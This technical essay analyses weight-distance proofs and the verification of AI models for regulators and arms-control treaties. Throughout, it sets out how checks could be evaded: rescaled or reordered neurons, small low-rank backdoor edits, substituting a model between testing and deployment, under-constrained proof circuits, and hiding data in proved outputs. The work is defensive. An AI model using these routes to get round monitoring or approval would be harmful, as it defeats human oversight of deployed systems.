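Two hidden neurons have incoming weights (1, 3) and outgoing weights (5, −2). Swapping the neurons changes these to (3, 1) and (−2, 5), but the network still computes the same function. The four weights change by 2, −2, −7 and 7, so the L2 distance between the two weight vectors is √106 ≈ 10.3, while the original vector has length 6.2 (own calculation).

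A GPT-2 layer has 3,072 such neurons, which a developer can put in any order. A large distance is therefore poor evidence that two models are unrelated. Someone who stole a model could reorder its neurons and truthfully report a distance close to that between two independent models. This does not hurt honest developers, because ordinary fine-tuning keeps every neuron in its place.

Rescaling is a more serious problem for a regulator. In the example above, dividing the outgoing weights by 1,000 and multiplying the incoming ones by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged, but a change of 0.001 in an outgoing weight then has the effect that a change of 1 had before. A company that prepares both the base model and the update could rescale the base model this way before committing to it, so that a small ε would permit a large change in behaviour. The regulator should therefore fix the scale of each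 layer before testing the base model, or have a trusted party commit to the base model (own reasoning).

### Proving that an update has low rank

Shang and Chen propose two more kinds of proof, which limit the form of an update instead of its length. The first limits the update's rank, which suits LoRA because LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices to each matrix. An update Δ has rank at most r if it is the sum of r matrices, each with entries aᵢbⱼ for some column vector a and row vector b.

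The proof turns the matrix into a polynomial in which the entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of XⁱYʲ, counting from zero. If Δ has rank at most r, its polynomial equals

f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + f_r(X)g_r(Y).

The prover commits to both models and to all the f and g. The verifier then picks a random point (x, y), and the prover opens the polynomials there so the verifier can check the equation. For example, the update with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one, and its polynomial is 1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY = (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y). At (3, 2), both sides equal 35. If the last entry were 5 instead of 4, the left side would be 41 and the check would fail (own calculation).

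Two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so for a 768 × 3,072 matrix and a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements, the soundness error is about 2⁻²⁴³ (own calculation). Unlike the projection test, this check has no slack. The opened values need masking, as in the sumcheck protocol. Shang and Chen omit this step, so the protocol they describe is not zero-knowledge.

When a developer adds a LoRA update to the base weights and stores the result in BF16, rounding errors give the difference from the base weights nearly full rank, so an honest update would fail a low-rank proof. The developer can instead keep the update's two thin matrices separate and commit to them directly. Their shapes guarantee that the update has low rank, so no rank proof is needed, as long as the deployed system uses the committed base model with the adapter (own reasoning).

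Ordinary updates that don't use LoRA also fail a tight rank limit. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates from four reinforcement learning runs had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum rank. Altaf agrees that such updates have nearly full rank by a simple count, but shows that a few directions are much stronger than the rest. This concentration doesn't identify an honest update either, because the difference between the two unrelated OLMo 2 models has almost the same concentration as a real fine-tuning update.

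Shang and Chen argue that harmful changes tend to have larger norm, higher rank or more changed weights than honest ones. Their example is a cloud service that is allowed to make updates of rank 4 but inserts a backdoor of rank 20. The proof would catch that service, but an attacker need not use rank 20. Zeroing two weights gives an update of rank at most two, and removing one direction from a matrix's output gives an update of rank one. One of Altaf's random updates had exactly the same singular values as the real update, and so the same rank and norm, but it still cut the mathematics score to 5.8%.

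### Proving that few weights changed

The second proof limits the number of changed weights to k. The prover commits to a declared update Δ′ with at most k nonzero entries, and to a list of zeros and ones that marks their positions. The verifier picks a random vector r, and the prover shows that

⟨r, W*⟩ − ⟨r, W₀⟩ = ⟨r, Δ′⟩.

If the company in the four-weight example declares only the last change, Δ′ is (0, 0, 0, 4), while the real difference is (2, −1, −2, 4). With r = (3, 5, 1, 2), the left side is 7 and the right side is 8, so the check fails (own calculation). An undeclared change goes undetected in one check with probability 1/p, where p is the size of the field.

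The prover must also show that every mark is 0 or 1, a step Shang and Chen leave out of their list of proofs. Without it, a cheating prover could mark one position with a large negative number to bring the total below k, no matter how many weights had changed (own reasoning).

Honest updates vary as much in how many weights they change as they do in length. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed between 4% and 31.5% of the weights in ten released models, ignoring differences of up to 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. In a model with 7 billion weights, even 4% is 280 million weights (own calculation).

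The number of changed weights also depends on how the developer stores numbers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training with 32-bit numbers instead of BF16. The models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse, because BF16 had rounded many small changes away. Altaf found that 77% to 98% of the weights were unchanged in a first round of BF16 training, and almost none in 32-bit training. A developer could therefore meet a sparsity limit by choosing a coarser number format, without changing what the model learns.

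We also can't tell from the number of changed weights how a model's behaviour has changed. Subramanian and colleagues trained two different sets of 4,096 weights in OLMo-1B. When they trained the weights they considered most important, the model's accuracy on science questions fell from about 61% to 26%, close to random guessing. When they trained randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, accuracy rose to 64%.

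Combining the limits doesn't rule out the smallest edits. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B satisfies a norm limit of 3.0, a rank limit of 4 and a sparsity limit of 100, while an ordinary reinforcement learning run on all weights would exceed the rank and sparsity limits (own reasoning).

### Limits for each layer and each weight

A policy can also freeze some layers, which takes only a proof that their weights are unchanged. This limits what a fine-tuner can do, but the frozen layers' outputs can still change because their inputs do. Subramanian and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices of OLMo-1B and left all the feedforward layers unchanged. Accuracy on the science questions still rose from about 61% to 67%.

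Honest changes are also spread widely across the model, so a regulator could freeze few layers without hindering honest developers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes a similar share of the weights in almost every matrix. The exceptions are the normalisation parameters, which set the scale of signals between layers and hardly change. In the run that trained all weights in *What Broke & Why*, these parameters moved by only about 0.0005%, so a very tight limit on them would barely restrict an honest developer.

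A limit on how much each weight can change is more promising against edits to a few weights. In both runs in *What Broke & Why*, no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its array. A limit at that level would have allowed both runs but ruled out setting an important weight to zero. An exact distance proof already has to show that no entry of the difference between the two weight vectors is too large, so proving a tighter range may add little work. But if every weight moved by the permitted 1%, the update could be about 1% as long as the model's weight vector, which is longer than the update from OLMo 2's preference training (own calculation).

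### Weighting the sensitive directions

A better measure would count a change more heavily where the model is more sensitive. One candidate is the Fisher-weighted distance, the square root of

F₁Δ₁² + F₂Δ₂² + … + FₙΔₙ².

Here Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i strongly affects the model's output probabilities on a chosen set of texts. Including these factors adds only one multiplication per weight to the exact distance proof. However, someone has to compute them honestly from the base model, and proving that computation would take far more work. A trusted provider of the base model could instead compute the factors and commit to them (own reasoning).

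The evidence for the Fisher-weighted distance is modest. Shenfeld and colleagues tested which measures of weight change predict how much a small image classifier forgets when it learns a new task. The Fisher-weighted distance explained 58% of the variation, no more than the spectral norm of the change, even though its Fisher factors came from the task being forgotten. The sum of absolute weight changes explained 34%. They didn't test the plain L2 distance.

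The best predictor was the KL divergence, which compares the two models' output probabilities. When measured on the new task, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Its advantage was smaller in language models, where it explained 71% in the same study. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across several language models and training methods.

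All of these measures also depend on the chosen texts. If a weight matters only when a secret trigger appears, and no text contains the trigger, its Fisher factor is close to zero and changing the weight barely affects the measured distance. An average over outputs can also hide important changes. Meng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left most word choices almost unchanged, while the gains in reasoning depended on the few that did change. A proof of measured performance, like the one by Liang and colleagues, can complement a distance bound by testing behaviour directly, but an auditor still has to choose texts on which the harmful behaviour would appear.

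## What would an auditor or a treaty inspectorate need besides the proof?

A distance proof shows that the vectors in two commitments are close. An auditor also needs evidence from outside the proof that the first commitment holds the weights somebody tested and that the second holds the weights now used to answer users. In a treaty between rival states, that evidence may have to come from inspectors and equipment inside the data centres.

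### One model from testing to deployment

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 7 billion weights, and a regulator must approve it before release. They could proceed like this:

1. The developer commits to the weights and sends the commitment C₀ to the regulator, who dates and stores it.
2. An evaluator tests the model, and the developer provides evidence that the answers came from the weights in C₀.
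3. The regulator approves C₀ and sets the bound ε for later versions.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model, commits to the new weights as C₁ and proves that they are within ε of those in C₀.
5. The regulator checks the proof and adds C₁ to a list of approved models.
6. While the new version is in use, the regulator picks outputs at random and asks for evidence that they came from the weights in C₁.

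The distance proof covers only step 4, one of the less compute-intensive steps. For a developer who releases weekly updates, commitments would take 12 to 15 hours a year on one A100 (own calculation).

The regulator also needs a rule for when no valid proof arrives. With an exact proof, a developer whose update is within the bound can always produce one, so a failure means that the update is too long or the software is faulty. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the same difficulty for treaties. Cheating becomes less risky if members can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but treating every bug as a violation soon makes the agreement collapse. Cankaya recommends looking for typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly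 revealing investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. For a distance proof, the series could start with a second proof from independently written software, continue with a comparison in a sealed room and end with a full retest (own reasoning).

### Ten updates in a row

A developer might prefer to prove that each version is close to the previous one. By the triangle inequality, the total distance is at most the sum of the individual distances:

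‖W₁₀ − W₀‖ ≤ ‖W₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖ + … + ‖W₁₀ − W₉‖ ≤ 10ε.

Ten updates of length ε move the model by 10ε if they all point in the same direction. In the four-weight example, the regulator allows a distance of 0.06, and the update (0.02, −0.01, −0.02, 0.04) has length 0.05. A developer who applied this update ten times would pass ten proofs and move the model by 0.5, which is 80% of the length of the original weight vector (own calculation).

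Honest updates add up more slowly because they usually point in largely unrelated directions. Ten updates of length ε at right angles to one another give a total of about 3.2ε (own calculation), which is still well over the limit.

The regulator should therefore require each proof to refer to C₀. This takes no more work than a proof about the previous version, because the developer has already committed to both models. But the requirement limits how long the developer can go without a new test. If each update has length d and is at right angles to all the others, a bound of 2d lasts for four updates and a bound of 3d for nine (own calculation). The developer then has to submit the current version for testing, and its commitment becomes the new reference. That test has to be as thorough as the first, or the developer could again move any distance in small steps. Training each update from the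 tested model instead of the latest version would avoid much of the drift.

### The tested weights and the running weights

A dishonest developer could commit to one model, let the evaluator test a second and serve a third to the public. Balan and colleagues describe two ways to use a commitment to guard against this. The developer can open the commitment for a regulator, who then sees the weights, or prove in zero knowledge that particular outputs are consistent with it.

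An evaluator can ask for such proofs for a random sample of the test answers. If a different model wrote a share p of the answers, an evaluator who checks n of them will find at least one substitute with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a share of 1%, 300 checks give a 95% chance. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 300 proofs would cost about $19, although that system isn't zero-knowledge (own calculation). The evaluator should sample each type of test separately, since a developer who wants to hide one dangerous skill only has to replace the answers about that skill (own reasoning).

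To check the running model, the regulator needs a complete record of its outputs to sample from. Cankaya proposes network taps, simple devices that hash all the traffic on the cables into and out of a group of servers. The regulator and the developer both receive the hashes, while the developer keeps the traffic. The regulator can later pick some of the hashes, and the developer must produce the matching data and show that an approved model generated it.

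Cankaya works out an example with 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. One proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes about 803 seconds on a GPU, so 100 GPUs can make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeed, the regulator can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. That limit still allows about 4.8 million violations a day (own calculation). These checks would catch a developer who had replaced the approved model for most users, but could easily miss one who used another model for a few chosen customers.

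*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) found that a proof that inference was executed correctly does not by itself show that the committed weights are meaningful.

A developer can change a deployed model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a LoRA adapter, giving it different instructions or giving it access to new tools. Cankaya's example rules for a treaty therefore require commitments to the software around the model as well as to every checkpoint. They also require approval even for models that a company uses only internally.

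All these proofs have to refer to the same commitments. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked proofs about data, training, testing and use into a single chain. They also note that zero-knowledge proofs have no widely adopted standard, so a treaty would have to specify its own formats.

### Undeclared models

A proof about declared models can't show that there are no others. The developer could run an unapproved model on the same servers, or in a data centre that the regulator doesn't know about.

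In *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest several ways to look for undeclared activity. States can search for hidden sites using satellite images and intelligence work, track specialised chips from the factory, and register who owns each chip. Inspectors can't repeatedly examine millions of chips, so they would check the hardware in a data centre thoroughly once and later re-examine small parts of it.

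Cankaya suggests testing whether a machine in a known data centre has room for an undeclared model. The inspector fills its memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then asks for pieces from random positions. Main memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast disk takes a few microseconds, so slow answers suggest that the machine has stored the data elsewhere. Filling the main memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their disks takes hours. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. The test also shows only that the machine was full at that moment, so the inspector has to monitor what the developer loads onto it afterwards.

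### Circuit errors and trusted setup

A proof system checks a set of equations, called a circuit, that somebody wrote to express the claim. If an equation is missing, a false claim may satisfy all the others and produce a valid proof. Such under-constrained circuits have accepted false statements with no visible sign of an error.

The range proof for the four-weight example shows how this can happen. If the bound is 0.04, the prover has to write −9 with six binary digits, which is impossible. But if the programmer forgot the equations b(1 − b) = 0, which force each digit to be 0 or 1, the prover can set the last "digit" to −9 and the others to 0. The sum is correct, so the verifier accepts that a distance of 0.05 is at most 0.04 (own calculation).

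Ordinary tests don't find this mistake because honest proofs still pass, so reviewers also have to try to prove false claims. They shouldn't assume a published protocol is complete, since Shang and Chen's sparsity proof lacks a similar check. In a treaty, two rival states could each write a circuit from the same public specification, and the developer would have to supply a valid proof for both. A cheating developer would then need an error in each circuit (own reasoning). A distance claim suits this approach because its circuit is far simpler than one for a whole language model.

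If the proof system needs a trusted setup, the parties can generate the public parameters jointly. The parameters are safe if at least one party destroys its secret contribution. Two rival states can both take part, and each can rely on its own honesty. A country that joins the treaty later has to trust that at least one of them was honest, or ask to add its own contribution. A transparent setup is simpler for a treaty with many members (own reasoning).

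### What repeated proofs reveal

One proof reveals only that the distance is at most ε, but a verifier who can keep choosing new thresholds can narrow down the distance by repeatedly halving the range. In the example, where the true distance is 0.05, the regulator knows at first that it is at most 0.06 and asks for a proof at 0.03, which the developer cannot provide. The developer fails again at 0.045, succeeds at 0.0525 and fails at 0.04875. After these four requests, the regulator knows that the distance lies between 0.04875 and 0.0525. Ten requests would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width (own calculation).

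Separate thresholds for each matrix reveal much more. A regulator could use them to learn how the changes are distributed across the model, and such statistics can reveal the subject of the training data.

Distances from public models also reveal information about a hidden model. If the verifier knows the hidden model's exact distances from two public ones, the difference between the squared distances gives a linear equation in the hidden weights. Recovering a model with 7 billion weights would take about 7 billion such equations. But a few distances may be enough to reveal which public model the developer started from (own reasoning).

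Each answer to a request at a new threshold reveals at most one bit, so the two sides can agree on a limit to the number of requests. Cankaya suggests a similar limit on faults in a sealed room, where a malicious device could reveal one bit by deliberately causing an error. The problem is easier to avoid with distance proofs, because the regulator can set ε before the first update and ask for one proof per version.

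Even one accepted proof reveals that two models are related, because unrelated models are usually much farther apart. If the proofs were public, competitors could see which products share a base model and when the developer switched to a new one. A state might learn that a rival's military model comes from a commercial one. The developer could show the proofs only to the regulator, or prove that a new model is within ε of one of the approved models without revealing which (own reasoning).

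### Sealed rooms, neutral data centres and "Plan A"

Cankaya wants a system that works between hostile states and that they can add to existing data centres. The preferred method is to repeat a random sample of the computation in a sealed room inside the developer's own facility. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, receive the same data and repeat the computation. A result leaves the room only if their outputs all match.

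Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback, and would replace the sealed room if they became efficient enough. No device under the verifier's control would then have to handle the developer's data. The proofs would still depend on the network taps and random sampling. Proofs for frontier training runs are further off, because the 2026 design for them is still a proposal.

This plan doesn't mention distance proofs, but they would fit with its list of approved models. A new model would enter the list by passing the full tests, and a slightly changed version could enter with a distance proof, if the members accept a small change in weights as enough evidence (own reasoning).

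Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer's own data centre would produce commitments to its code, data and weights. Later, the developer would send the encrypted data to the neutral centre, which would check it against the commitments and run the agreed tests without letting either side see the data. The Oxford report concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

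It also suggests using commitments as fingerprints that identify a model. A separate problem is designing a fingerprint that a developer can't manipulate to make two nearly identical models look different. Distance proofs don't solve this, because a developer who wants to hide the relationship can reorder the neurons or decline to give a proof.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has also proposed Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it as a deal between the United States and China to pause software progress just before AI systems start improving themselves explosively, while continuing to build up computing power. The group thought zero-knowledge proofs needed too much computation. In an online exchange in August 2026, a reader who had tested small models agreed that proving one output token took over a million times as much computation as producing it.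 But the reader argued that this was still practical, because a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove one token in a billion. A cheating developer could then expect to get about a billion false tokens past the check, carrying only a few gigabytes of hidden information.

A contributor to the plan replied that a proof has to cover every token in the context, the text the model has read so far. With 10,000 tokens of context, this multiplies the proving work by about 10,000, so the data centre could prove only one token in ten trillion (own calculation).

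To avoid this, the reader then suggested that the developer publish hashes of the intermediate results that the model stores for each token. Each proof would cover only the step from the stored results to the next token. But each false step could then hide about 30 kilobytes of information in its stored results. The total that could be hidden would rise from a few gigabytes to tens of terabytes, enough for several copies of a model with a trillion weights.

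The million-fold overhead estimate is probably far too high for a well-designed system. The specialised provers from Solberg and Anthropic need roughly 40 to 90 times the original computation, and they cover whole texts, including the context. With 0.1% of its computing power, a data centre could prove about one text in 40,000 to 90,000 (own calculation). The reader's tests reproduced the GPU's floating-point arithmetic exactly, which made proving about ten times slower than with a whole-number version of the model. However, the whole-number version sometimes produces a different token from the real model. The reader estimates that tolerating these mismatches lets a developer hide about 0.3 bits in each token.

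This affects step 6 of the approval process, without which the distance proof provides little evidence about the model in use. It doesn't change the amount of computation a distance proof requires.

### Direct comparison and trusted hardware

The parties can load both models into a sealed, jointly inspected machine and compute the distance there. This takes seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, has no rounding error from fixed-point encoding and needs no circuit. The machine can also compare the two models' answers, which measures the change in behaviour better than distance does. If the parties later find a better test, they only have to change the program.

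Cankaya cites a precedent from nuclear arms control, a system called CIVET that analysed radiation measurements from warheads and gave inspectors only a yes or no. Cankaya would copy data between the parties' computers with optical splitters, so that the parties don't both have to trust the same complex electronics. The splitters are pieces of fused glass fibre, which both sides can inspect.

The main risk is that information leaks from the room containing the developer's weights and the verifier's computers. At one kilobit per second, leaking a model with 7 billion weights would take about three and a half years, but leaking a one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute (own calculation). Cankaya notes that even a few leaked bits could matter here. A sealed room also convinces only people who trust at least one of the computers in it.

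Trusted hardware can provide evidence of which model it ran. Harack and colleagues point out that some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden during a computation and can produce a signed statement of what the chip ran. Such a chip could confirm that each answer was computed with the weights in C₁, using far less extra computation than an inference proof. It could also compute the distance between two models. For a regulator that trusts the manufacturer, this may be the most practical option, because it requires neither a new facility nor better proofs.

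Rival states have good reasons not to trust the manufacturer. An opponent might extract the chip's secret key or persuade the manufacturer to hand it over, and then sign false statements. Nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, and researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip without adding or moving any components. Cankaya reports that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

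A distance proof avoids both kinds of risk. The developer makes it on its own computers, so the verifier's equipment never comes near the weights. Anyone can check the proof, including treaty members who have no inspectors and courts that become involved years later. A correct proof remains valid even if the developer built every chip used to make it.

The regulator still needs some way to test a secret model. If it uses a sealed room for that, it can also compare two models there with almost no extra effort, so a distance proof adds little. The proof is more useful when the developer releases many small updates and each use of the room risks a leak. It is also useful when countries without a computer in the room want to check the result (own reasoning).

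### Secrets that must last for decades

Some models may have to stay secret for decades, and a developer cannot take back a published commitment if someone later breaks its secrecy. The developer of such a model should therefore use a perfectly hiding commitment, such as a Pedersen commitment. The proof published with it must give the same protection, or it could leak the weights that the commitment hides (own reasoning).

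Encrypted weights carry a similar risk. Anyone who copies them on their way to a neutral data centre can keep them until the encryption fails. Cankaya avoids this by requiring that confidential data never leave the developer's facility, even in encrypted form. A distance proof doesn't require the developer to send the weights anywhere either.

The binding property of Pedersen commitments has become harder to judge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but the statement doesn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether elliptic-curve commitments are affected.

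If they are, the weights in existing Pedersen commitments would stay hidden, but anyone who knew the method could forge distance proofs. Even a proof that a regulator had checked and dated earlier would be less convincing, because the prover might already have known the method. The two companies that found the weaknesses also develop models that a regulator might want to check (own reasoning).

The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, and both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. The standards cover encryption and digital signatures, so they don't specify which commitment or proof system a regulator should use. But they rely on lattices and hash functions, as do the main alternatives to elliptic-curve commitments.

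Harack and colleagues suggest making several commitments to the same data with different hash algorithms. A developer who wanted to change the data later would have to break all of them. However, using several algorithms also weakens secrecy, because a weakness in any one of them could reveal information about the weights. Each commitment should therefore include its own fresh random number, and the developer should avoid older algorithms (own reasoning).

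A treaty can also plan to replace its commitments. While the old scheme is still secure, the developer commits to the same weights under a new one and proves that both commitments contain the same weights, which is a distance proof with ε = 0. The proof has to handle both schemes, so it takes more work than subtracting one commitment from the other. If the developer waits until the old scheme is broken, it can no longer prove which weights the regulator tested, and the regulator has to test the model again (own reasoning).
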